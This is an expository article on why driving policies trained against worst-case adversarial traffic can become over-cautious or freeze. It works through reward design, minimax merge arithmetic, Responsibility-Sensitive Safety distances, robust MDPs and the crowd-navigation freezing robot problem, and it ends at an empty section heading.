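# Over-Conservatism and Freezing in Driving Policies Trained Against Worst-Case Traffic

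## Worst-case training and what counts as timid driving

Over-conservatism is a fault of automated driving in which a car gives up progress or comfort without becoming any safer. For example, a self-driving car may wait at the end of a slip road, the short lane that feeds vehicles onto a motorway. Traffic in the nearest lane is steady but not dense, and the car lets occasional gaps pass that most human drivers would use. It has not had a collision, but its passenger is delayed and a queue is forming behind it.

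Some researchers suspect that training driving software against worst-case traffic makes timid driving more likely. In this method, a second program controls the simulated road users around the car, and developers train or choose that program to make the car do badly. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Attacks to Curricula* that an unrestrained opponent of this kind can make a driving policy overly cautious. Whether it does depends on what the training optimises and how one defines timid driving.

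### What the driver learns from

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a driving policy by trial and error in a simulator. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the car senses into steering and acceleration several times a second. After each step, the simulator gives a number called the reward. An episode is one drive, which ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, with later ones usually counting a little less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. The policy under study is called the ego policy, and the car it drives is the ego vehicle.

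Developers have to express everything they want from a driver in the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalises a scrape at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some developers therefore scale the penalty with the square of the car's speed. Progress terms reward distance along the route, speed or arrival. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and braking, sharp steering and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Many rewards also penalise leaving the road.

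A recent example shows how short the list can be. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a system for training drivers against hostile traffic, with this reward at each step:

$$R_t = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,v_t + R_{\text{success}} - P_{\text{collision}} - P_{\text{offroad}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance covered along the route and $v_t$ is the speed. Arriving adds 10, and colliding or leaving the road subtracts 10 and ends the episode. The formula has no comfort term, which is common. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave comfort out, and they think this makes the learned driving worse. Under the ADV-0 reward, a car that never moves scores zero, which is worse than arriving but better than crashing in the first few metres.

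How the reward terms are weighted matters as much as which terms are included. *Driving is a Game*, a 2025 paper on a planner that combines prediction with game theory, gives progress a weight of 0.9, comfort a weight of 0.15 and a collision a penalty of 1.5. In tests that removed one term at a time, losing progress hurt performance most on one set of test drives, while the collision terms mattered more on a set with more interaction between vehicles. Terms can also be multiplied instead of added. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed, lane position and closeness to a collision, none of which can fall below 0.1. Bad driving therefore reduces the reward for progress, and a stationary car gets no reward at all.

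Abouelazm and colleagues note that risk goes up as soon as a car leaves standstill, so a reward that covers only safety gives the policy no reason to set off. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem on a simulated highway, where a reward for avoiding collisions taught the car to avoid them but left it "too conservative", so a speed bonus had to be added. Penalizing each second of waiting can cause the opposite problem. A car stuck behind a fixed obstacle may get a higher total reward by driving into it than by waiting, because the waiting penalties eventually add up to more than the crash penalty.

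### Training against the worst case

So far the reward says nothing about who else is on the road. In ordinary training the other vehicles follow recorded traffic or a model of it. Worst-case training, also known as minimax training, replaces them with an adversary, one or more simulated road users trained or chosen to make the ego policy do badly. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi \in \Psi}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

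where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the ego policy, $\psi$ for those of the adversary and $\Psi$ for the set of adversaries that the developer allows, for instance those whose driving is physically plausible. The bracket holds the return: the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, added up over the episode, with the discount factor $\gamma$ (slightly below 1) shrinking later rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance. The formula reads from the inside out. For any given ego policy, find the adversary that drags its average return lowest; then pick the ego policy whose lowest value is highest. Ordinary traffic does not appear in it except as one of the many things an adversary could do.

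The method goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots. A policy trained in a simulator tends to fail when friction or weight differs from what the simulator assumed. Pinto and colleagues treated every such mismatch as an extra force on the robot and trained a second network, the adversary, to apply the most damaging forces it could, for example to the foot of a hopping robot. Solving the resulting game exactly is impractical, so they alternated between training the robot with the adversary frozen and training the adversary with the robot frozen. The idea has older roots in H-infinity control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance within a bound, and in Morimoto and Doya's 2005 work on robust reinforcement learning.

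ADV-0 alternates between training the adversary and training the ego policy. In one round, the simulator loads a nine-second scene recorded on real roads. The adversary, a network that has already learned from such recordings how vehicles tend to move, proposes 32 future paths for another vehicle in the scene. The software estimates the ego policy's return against each path by comparing the path with up to five of the ego vehicle's latest drives in the same scene. It then updates the adversary to make paths with low estimated returns more likely. After that, the adversary stays fixed while the ego policy trains. The software draws a path at random, heavily favoring those with low estimated returns, and the ego policy drives against it before receiving an ordinary reinforcement learning update. After five ego updates, the software updates the adversary again.

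How much the training affects the policy depends on the adversary's strength. Pinto and colleagues point out that with a zero-strength adversary, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. An adversary that is far too strong can always stop the robot from doing its task. ADV-0 limits its adversary by penalizing departures from the patterns of recorded traffic. The term "worst case" slightly overstates what these methods do, because the objective still averages over random outcomes. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that a rare catastrophe counts in Pinto's method only through its effect on that average.

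Pinto and colleagues compared the best policy trained with an adversary to the best trained without one, testing both without disturbances. The adversarially trained policy scored higher on a running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and a walking one (5,854 against 5,418), tied on a balancing task, and scored slightly lower on a swimmer and a hopper. So worst-case training does not necessarily hurt performance under normal conditions. But none of these robots had to share its space with anyone, and they had little opportunity to wait for a better moment.

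An early test on a driving task was less encouraging. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put one simulated car on a three-lane road and let an adversary disturb its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. When the adversary directly opposed the driver, one failure was that the driver became "too conservative" and performed poorly. There were no other vehicles on the road, so this caution was a response to unreliable controls and is weak evidence about merging or giving way.

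### An adversary that lowers the score and one that seeks a crash

The min-max formula describes a zero-sum game in which the adversary's reward is the ego policy's reward with the sign reversed. The adversary gains from anything that lowers the ego policy's return, whether that is a crash, a trip off the road, a delay or, if the reward covers comfort, a rough ride. A good deal of work on driving instead rewards the adversary only for collisions. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning* uses a typical scale, giving its adversary 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. This is no longer a minimax game, because the adversary's reward is not the negative of the ego policy's, although papers often describe both arrangements as adversarial training.

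Researchers disagree about whether zero-sum or collision-seeking adversaries are better. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the collision-seeking kind. They argue that because a driving reward mixes safety with efficiency and comfort, a zero-sum adversary may only slow the car or make the ride uncomfortable, and never find the dangerous weaknesses. The argument for the zero-sum adversary in ADV-0 is that one that only seeks collisions misses every other kind of failure, and the ego policy ends up fitted to a few types of crash.

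*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* has numbers on this. When the software picked attacks for collisions alone, the ego vehicle crashed in 57% of runs and failed in some other way in 8%. When it picked them for the lowest estimated return, crashes fell to 51% and other failures rose to 21%. The paper's examples of such failures include cars that stall at an intersection without touching anything. Ego policies that had trained against the return-based adversary also crashed less in later tests, 24% of the time against 27%. (The match with the ego policy's reward is close but not exact, because the quick estimate leaves out the small bonus for speed.)

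The two results don't really conflict, because Fan and colleagues' adversary alters what the car observes rather than the traffic, which is a different task from steering a neighbouring vehicle. It is harder to say how the adversary's objective affects timidity. A zero-sum adversary gains reward whenever the ego vehicle stalls, so it can easily exploit an ego policy that stops too readily. A collision-seeking adversary gains nothing when the ego vehicle is parked out of reach. In both cases the ego policy's own reward normally includes a term for progress, which may matter more than the adversary's objective.

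### When caution becomes a fault

Over-conservatism is judged by comparing policies in ordinary traffic, meaning traffic that behaves as human road users usually do, so low speed alone does not establish it. Suppose two policies each complete ten thousand merges with the same number of crashes and near misses, but the first waits four seconds on average, while the second waits twenty and brakes hard twice as often. The second is over-conservative relative to the first because the extra waiting and braking did not make it safer.

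Slowing for a real hazard is therefore not timid driving. If a child runs into the road, any good policy brakes, and the delay helps prevent a collision. Much of what adversarial training is meant to teach is good driving of this kind. In ADV-0's illustrations, the trained car yields at an intersection or slows in time for an aggressive cut-in, where an untrained one crashes. The same car would be over-conservative if it braked just as hard for every vehicle in the next lane, including the great majority that were never going to cut in, and crashed no less often than a smoother rival. A test against the adversary alone cannot distinguish these two behaviors, because nearly every hazard in it is real. When a policy is both slower and somewhat safer, someone has to decide how much delay a given drop in crashes is worth, because a definition of over-conservatism cannot settle that.

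Freezing is the extreme case, in which the policy stops or hesitates indefinitely although a safe way forward exists. The car on the slip road is frozen if it never merges, but a car waiting at a red light or behind a lorry that blocks the only lane is not. Robotics has a similar problem, called the freezing robot problem, in which a robot halts in a dense crowd because its planner doesn't account for people making room.

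Time headway and time to collision both measure how close a vehicle is to the one ahead, and they are easy to confuse. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, which gives the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. If two cars are 30 metres apart and both travel at 15 metres per second, the follower has a headway of two seconds and no finite time to collision, since the gap is not closing. If the leader slows to 10 metres per second, the headway is still two seconds but the time to collision is six. Abouelazm and colleagues consider time to collision the better warning sign, because a small value requires an immediate response whereas a short headway may be harmless.

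Developers include both headway and time-to-collision in rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes headway terms as a way to discourage tailgating and time-to-collision terms as penalties for imminent danger. In the comfort setting of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car-following reward is twice a time-to-collision score plus one and a half times a headway score, minus the square of jerk. These terms are sensible while the car is moving, but its headway grows without limit as it slows towards a halt, and once stopped it is no longer closing on anything ahead. Unless the developer caps such terms or rewards progress enough, a car that stops instead of merging gets the highest score on both.

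## Why the worst-case objective favours waiting

In a simple game model of the merge, the car on the slip road receives a reward of 10 for merging successfully, −100 for a collision and −1 for each step it waits. A car that waits through a whole 20-step episode therefore ends with −20. A driver in the nearest motorway lane either leaves the gap open or speeds up and closes it. If the gap closes while the car is merging, the two collide.

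### The merge in numbers

Let $q$ be the probability that the other driver closes the gap. Merging at once is then worth, on average,

$$10(1-q) - 100q = 10 - 110q$$

and waiting out the episode is worth −20. Merging is the better choice when $q$ is below 30/110, or about 0.27. If two drivers in a hundred close the gap, merging is worth 7.8, almost 28 points more than waiting. (Two crashes per hundred merges would be an appalling record on a real road, and a realistic collision cost would be far higher than 100, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

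A worst-case adversary sets $q = 1$ against a policy that merges, which gives merging a return of −100. Waiting returns −20 regardless of $q$, so the minimax objective selects waiting. This choice doesn't depend on how often real drivers close the gap, so it stays the same even if they would leave the gap open 98 times in 100. A policy that merges with probability $p$ has a worst-case return of $-20 - 80p$, so merging only some of the time is also worse than always waiting.

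In ordinary traffic, it often makes sense for the policy to wait a few steps and merge later. If the gap alongside has a $q$ of 0.1, merging into it is worth −1, while letting it pass and taking a gap with a $q$ of 0.02 one step later is worth 6.8. The worst-case adversary closes the later gap too, so waiting doesn't lead to a better one. The policy still waits at every step and is on the slip road when the episode ends. This behaviour is freezing when it occurs in ordinary traffic, where most of those gaps would have stayed open.

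### Making waiting more expensive

An obvious remedy is to charge more for waiting. If a merge pays $S$, a crash costs $C$ and waiting out the episode costs $W$, merging is better whenever

$$q < \frac{S+W}{S+C}$$

Against an adversary that sets $q = 1$, the car goes only if the waiting penalty $W$ is greater than $C$. In the merge game, $W$ would have to exceed 100. The threshold for $q$ would then be above 1, so the policy would merge into any gap, including one that another car is visibly closing. With $W = 50$, the policy still freezes against the adversary, and in ordinary traffic it would accept a 54% chance of a crash. No single value of $W$ makes the policy move in the worst case while keeping it careful in ordinary traffic.

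The formula also shows that a larger collision penalty has no effect on a policy that already waits in the worst case. Once the penalty for a crash exceeds the penalty for waiting, waiting is optimal, so crash penalties of 101 and one million produce the same policy. The size of the penalty matters only when the adversary leaves some chance of success.

A reward for distance can make crashing score higher than waiting. Under the ADV-0 reward, if the simulator counts distance in metres, a car that drives more than ten metres further and then crashes scores higher than one that stays where it is, because the reward for the extra distance exceeds the crash penalty. This gives the policy an incentive, though a poor one, to keep moving even when it predicts the worst case.

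Discounting also limits the total penalty for freezing. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to no more than 20, even if the car waits forever. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 100, the same as the penalty for a crash. A developer who picks a lower factor to make training more stable therefore also lowers the penalty for waiting indefinitely.

The same problem arises beyond driving. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes over-conservatism as a known shortcoming of worst-case optimisation, which may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to adversaries that are too capable. In its example, a helicopter controller's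 adversary may set physical properties to impossible values, so the controller has to sacrifice real-world performance to handle conditions that cannot occur.

Dong and colleagues' diagnosis fits the merge game. If the developer limits the adversary to a $q$ of 0.1, merging is worth −1 at worst and the car merges. *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game* (Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers, 2017) varies the adversary's strength continuously by penalising the size of its disturbances. With a very high penalty the adversary does nothing, and as the penalty falls it disturbs the robot more. So the minimax objective produces freezing only when the adversary is strong enough.

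### A merge that the car can abandon

Real merges are rarely all-or-nothing. A driver can edge towards the lane, see the other car accelerate, and drop back. Suppose that backing out costs 5 for the braking and lost time, and that the car then waits for the rest of the episode. An attempt is now worth

$$10(1-q) - 25q = 10 - 35q$$

It beats waiting whenever $q$ is below about 0.86, up from 0.27. At a $q$ of 0.02 the attempt is worth 9.3.

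If the policy can back out of a merge, an attempt against an adversary that closes every gap is worth −25, while waiting is still worth −20. The policy still waits, but its margin has fallen from 80 points to 5, so a small weakness in the adversary can now change the decision. If the adversary has to drive a physically plausible car and closes only 80% of gaps, an attempt is worth −18 and the policy tries to merge. Without the option to back out, merging against the same adversary would be worth −78.

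The option to back out of a merge helps only if the adversary has to act while the car can still return to its own lane. If the adversary can wait until after that point and then close the gap, the option is worthless, and the game is the same as it was without it. Whether the adversary can do this depends on speeds and distances. A vehicle thirty metres back cannot cover that distance in the last half-second of a merge, but one driving alongside can swerve at any moment. If a simulator gives the adversary unrealistic acceleration, distance no longer protects the car, and the policy no longer benefits from learning to merge in stages.

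### Following distance

The same reasoning determines how much room a car leaves on an open road. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed $v$ and the one in front brakes to a stop. The follower takes $\rho$ seconds to react, then brakes at a rate $b_{\text{ego}}$. It covers $v\rho$ metres before braking and $v^2/2b_{\text{ego}}$ metres while braking. The leader, braking at $b_{\text{lead}}$, covers $v^2/2b_{\text{lead}}$. If the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, the follower needs a gap of at least

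$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and ego braking of 6 m/s², the first two terms come to 15 and 75 metres. The rest depends on how hard the leader might brake. The last column of the table gives the number of cars that could pass a point in one lane each hour if every car were five metres long and kept this gap.

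| Hardest braking assumed of the leader | Gap needed | Time headway | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 0.5 s | 5,400 |
| 9 m/s² | 40 m | 1.3 s | 2,400 |
| Instant stop | 90 m | 3.0 s | about 1,100 |

The traffic is the same in every row, and the follower's gap grows sixfold only because the follower assumes the leader will brake harder. The longest gap, in the bottom row, is for a deceleration that no car can reach by braking. A worst-case adversary with no physical limit on its braking trains the policy for that case.

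Some worst-case thinking is still necessary, because a car that reacts only to current speeds follows much too closely. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes an emergency braking system that acts when the time to collision falls to two seconds. If the follower drives at 10 metres per second and the leader at 9.99, the system does nothing until the cars are two centimetres apart. The paper argues that a good driver prepares for unexpected but reasonable events and ignores unreasonable ones, since too much protection leads to extremely defensive driving.

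### What others may reasonably do

A year earlier, the same three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, had turned this idea into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, with formulas for how much room a car must keep and how it must respond when it has too little. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. If drivers had to plan for the extreme worst case, they write, "driving becomes impossible". A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from steering into it, and the only way to avoid every such position would be not to drive.

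The RSS minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the bracket with a plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula is the earlier calculation with one more precaution, that the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ while it is still reacting. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$, and this limit is what separates RSS from an unrestricted worst case. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

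Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this limit the "no comet" assumption, because the rear car need not prepare for a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it dead. RSS also requires a driver behind to brake once the distance ahead becomes unsafe and the reaction time has passed. A motorway driver who speeds up to close an adequate gap breaks this rule, so a merging car that follows RSS doesn't have to treat that as the expected response. In the merge game, this rules out an adversary that can always choose $q = 1$.

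The trade-off is that some crashes remain possible. If a leader brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the safety proof no longer holds and the follower may hit it. Hasuo thinks it unrealistic to expect zero accidents from RSS, since human drivers won't always follow its rules.

Whether the resulting distances are still too long depends on the speed and the parameters. Hasuo quotes an example with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². These values can be compared with the two-second rule for human drivers, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page describes as an intuitive way to leave a safe distance without calculating anything. At 10 metres per second, the RSS formula gives 11 metres and the two-second rule gives 20. At 30 metres per second, RSS gives 70 metres and the two-second rule gives 60. The two are equal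 at about 25 metres per second (90 km/h), so with these values RSS is less cautious than the human rule in town and more cautious on a motorway.

Most of the 70 metres comes from assuming that the follower brakes only half as hard as the leader. If the follower also braked at 8 m/s², the formula would give about 11 metres. Hasuo chooses the lower figure for comfort, so that the follower can stop without emergency braking. The long gap is therefore partly meant to avoid harsh stops, though it does not avoid them completely. Hasuo concedes that the prescribed responses may be "quite harsh" for comfort and fuel use, and recommends arranging things so that the car seldom needs them.

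Given its assumptions, the formula leaves little room for shorter distances. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the rule for cars in line is both safe and optimal. Objecting to the distances therefore means objecting to the parameters, which are partly a social choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between assertive driving, which a society accepts, and aggressive driving, which it doesn't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values.

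Long safety distances add most to a car's timidity when it merges. A car that joined the motorway at 30 metres per second and wanted 70 metres both in front and behind would need a gap of about 145 metres, including its own length, or nearly five seconds of traffic. If every driver in the lane kept exactly two seconds behind the car ahead, such a gap would never appear unless someone made room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an even stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car may change lanes only if everyone else can carry on undisturbed, and they expect a car driving that way to block traffic.

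### How unlikely misfortunes get chained together

Limiting each hostile move does not settle how many the adversary can make in a row. The theory of robust Markov decision processes addresses that question. A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward for each step, and the probability of every possible next state. In a robust version, the developer doesn't know those probabilities exactly and specifies a set of possible values, and the policy must do as well as it can against the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats this as a two-player game, which makes it similar to adversarial training.

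Most methods assume that the set is rectangular. In symbols, the full set $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of separate sets, one for each state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

The adversary can then choose the worst probabilities for each state and action independently, so a bad outcome in one state doesn't rule out another in the next. This kind of uncertainty is called rectangular because, if two uncertain quantities can each take any value in a range regardless of the other, the possible pairs fill a rectangle, with the worst pair at a corner.

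Researchers make this assumption because it makes the problem solvable. A computer can start at the last step, find the worst outcome for each action, choose the action whose worst outcome is best, and work backwards. In the merge game, let $V_k$ be the worst-case value with $k$ steps left. Then

$$V_k = \max\{-100,\; -1 + V_{k-1}\}, \qquad V_0 = 0$$

The first term represents merging into a gap that closes, and the second represents waiting one more step. Working backwards gives −1, −2 and so on down to −20, with waiting chosen every time. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the rectangular assumption can make policies overly conservative, but that without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

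The rectangular adversary can produce traffic very unlike real traffic. Suppose each of the 20 steps offers a fresh gap with an independent 2% chance of closing. The adversary closes all 20, which has a probability of about one in $10^{34}$ in ordinary traffic, where 99 episodes in 100 would have at most two closed gaps.

Milder risk measures go wrong in the same way if developers apply them at every step. Rigter illustrates this with conditional value at risk, the average over some worst fraction of outcomes. His example has two steps, each with an equal chance of a good or bad turn, and four equally likely final costs. The worst half of the runs cost 2 and 4, so their average is 3. If one instead takes the worst half at each step, both turns are always bad and the cost is 4, which is the average over only the worst quarter of runs.

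In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) propose limiting how many times the adversary can depart from normal conditions. Their formula sets a limit that covers nearly every real case, provided the departures are independent. For 20 steps with a 2% chance of a departure at each, the formula gives a limit of four at 99% confidence, which is higher than the exact figure of two but much lower than 20. Independence is a strong assumption on roads, because ice or fog can make many drivers brake late on the same morning. A limit that assumes independence would then be too low.

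Limiting the adversary is not enough to make the car merge. Suppose the adversary can close only one gap per episode. Waiting doesn't use up that move, so the threat is the same at every step and a merge still scores −100 in the worst case. The result changes if the car can also back out. If the adversary closes the gap during the first attempt, the car drops back with a penalty of 5. The adversary then has no moves left, so the next attempt succeeds and brings a reward of 10. The total is about 5, far better than the −20 for waiting. This works only if the car notices that the adversary has moved, as in Mannor and colleagues' adaptive model, where the decision-maker sees each departure after it occurs and can plan accordingly.

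A neural network that controls a hostile car at every step has much the same freedom as a rectangular adversary, unless the developer adds a budget or a penalty. Its earlier hostile moves don't limit its later ones. The adversary in ADV-0 is more constrained because it commits to a whole path in advance, so it cannot respond to each new attempt to merge. An adversary that has learned imperfectly may also miss the worst move in many states, so the theory gives an upper limit on how hostile the traffic could be.

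### When waiting is not the safe choice

The merge game makes waiting a refuge, because the adversary has no way to push its value below −20. In other situations a zero-sum adversary does best by blocking the road. Consider a two-lane road where the ego vehicle is behind a hostile car. The hostile car can crawl along in its own lane, or it can swerve into the next lane. The ego vehicle can stay behind or overtake. Its returns, using the values from the merge game, are:

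| | Hostile car crawls | Hostile car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stays behind | −20 | 10 |
| Ego vehicle overtakes | 10 | −100 |

If the hostile car must commit before it sees the ego vehicle's move, always staying behind is a mistake, because the hostile car will crawl and hold the return at −20. The best worst-case policy is to overtake at random about 21% of the time, which gives an average return of about −13.6. If the hostile car can respond after seeing whether the ego vehicle pulls out, staying behind is again the best choice, because the hostile car will block the ego vehicle if it stays behind but swerve at it if it overtakes.

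Under the form of rectangularity above, the adversary can choose a different response to each action. Robust decision theory also has a weaker form, s-rectangularity, which still treats states independently but ties together the adversary's responses to different actions in the same state. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), this makes worst-case values less conservative but harder to compute. S-rectangularity would change nothing in the original merge game, because the adversary loses nothing by closing every gap whether or not anyone is merging.

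Sometimes the hostile car can attack only by blocking. If the developer forbids it to swerve and the other lane is clear, staying behind is worth −20 and overtaking is worth 10, so worst-case training teaches the policy to overtake. ADV-0's adversary provoked failures of this kind when it made the ego car stall at intersections, and training on them gives the ego policy an incentive to learn to move.

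Stopping can also lead to a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out in *Vision Zero* that emergency systems brake very hard, some at 1.5 g, and that the car behind may then hit the braking car. They prefer gentler braking that starts earlier. If a simulator has no traffic behind the ego vehicle, or if that traffic always stops in time, these rear-end crashes never happen in training, so stopping appears safer than it is.

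Adding the danger to the merge game does not by itself improve the driving. Suppose the adversary can also send a lorry into the back of the waiting car on the last step. The worst-case penalty is then 120 for waiting and 100 for merging, so the policy merges even though the adversary can close the gap. Every option now ends in a crash at worst, as in the unavoidable scenarios discussed later, and the worst-case objective only selects the one with the lower penalty.

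## Freezing when other people are assumed not to give way

A robot can freeze even when nobody is trying to make it fail. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem in crowds of ordinary pedestrians. Once a crowd is complex enough, existing planners rate every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. People cross such crowds all the time because others shift a little to let them by.

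*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument and tests a remedy in a busy university dining hall. Trautman counts both halting and needless evasive manoeuvres as freezing, and he considers such manoeuvres dangerous as well as slow. In one run, a robot trying to make way for people drove into a wall.

### Why better predictions are not enough

A crowd planner first predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a path that avoids those places. The simplest predictor assumes that people keep their speed and direction apart from random changes, and the effect of those changes accumulates. Suppose a walker's sideways speed changes at random by about 0.3 metres per second each second. Earlier changes have more time to carry the walker off course, so the standard deviation of the sideways position after $T$ seconds is

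$$\sigma_T = 0.3\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + T^2}$$

This gives 0.3 metres after one second and 2.2 metres after five. To avoid 95% of the possible positions, the robot has to keep clear of a strip 1.2 metres wide after one second and almost 9 metres wide after five, and a few such strips cover a room.

Many researchers therefore blamed the uncertainty. Some built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot replans several times a second and can correct its mistakes. Trautman agrees that this works when the crowd is sparse, but he argues that it cannot work in general. The planner picks the path $r$ with the lowest expected cost

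$$J(r) = \int c(r, x_1, \dots, x_n)\; p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid z)\; dx$$

where $x_i$ is the path of person $i$, $z$ stands for everything the robot has observed so far, and the cost $c$ is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the robot knows everyone's path exactly, the integral disappears and the cost is simply $c(r, \bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_n)$, with $\bar{x}_i$ the known paths. The floor area is fixed, and each additional person occupies more of it. The cost of even the best path therefore rises with the number of people, and any uncertainty about their paths can only raise it further.

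Trautman's claim that the penalty rises without limit holds only if people's paths fill the whole floor and every further collision adds to the penalty. Freezing can happen under much weaker conditions. Four people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor, and even a perfect forecast of their paths leaves no way through.

The forecast in this proof is "perfect" only in a restricted sense. The probability $p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid z)$ doesn't contain $r$, so the forecast for the people is the same whichever way the robot goes. A forecast that included how people would respond to each possible robot path would show the gap that opens when the robot approaches. More precise models of how individuals walk don't supply this information about their response.

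### Predicting everyone's path together

One remedy is to predict what people will do given the robot's path, assuming they give way to it. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd, and he expects such a robot to be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths jointly.

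A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here the paths a person might take. Trautman fitted it to recorded pedestrian paths, which are mostly straight with gentle bends. If a person's destination is known, the planner treats it as an observation of the end of the path, which narrows the prediction for the whole path. The planner models the robot's path the same way, with the robot's goal as the endpoint.

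So far the predictions are independent. The method then multiplies them by a factor that makes close encounters unlikely:

$$p(r, x_1, \dots, x_n \mid z) \;\propto\; p(r \mid z)\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid z)\;\prod_{\text{pairs}}\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

The last two products run over every pair in the crowd, including pairs with the robot, and over every time step $\tau$, where $d(\tau)$ is the distance between the pair. The parameter $h$ sets how close is too close, and Trautman took it from the closest approach between real pedestrians. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths coincide, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at three times $h$.

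A simplified example shows why this gets the robot moving. Two people walk towards the robot side by side, with their centres 1.2 metres apart, and $h$ is half a metre. The robot's preferred path runs between them. The typical sideways variation is 0.4 metres for each person and 0.8 metres for the robot, and the robot is level with the pair for three time steps. The table compares three joint futures and omits the small factor for the distance between the two people. The second column scores how natural the paths are, with 1 for everyone walking straight on.

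| Joint future | Naturalness of the paths | Factor for closeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes straight on | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Robot swerves 2 m to one side | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Robot goes straight on, each person moves 0.4 m aside | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A noncooperative planner assumes that the people will follow their most likely paths, so it can choose only between the first two rows, and it swerves. The joint model also includes the third row, which is four times as likely as the swerve. Small adjustments by several people are more natural than a large one by the robot alone.

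There are too many possible futures to list, so the software draws random paths for the robot and each person from their separate predictions, combines them into joint samples, and weights each sample by the closeness factor. It uses the robot's path in the most probable joint future as the plan, carries out the first step, and repeats the process with new observations.

This updating is meant to deal with people who don't cooperate. If a walker keeps walking straight as the robot approaches, the prediction for that walker narrows around the straight path. Once the likely sideways variation has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1 metres, a 0.4-metre sidestep has a naturalness of only 0.0003 per person, and the robot's swerve becomes the more probable future. Trautman reports that the robot went round unyielding people in his trials.

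### The recorded crowd and the dining hall

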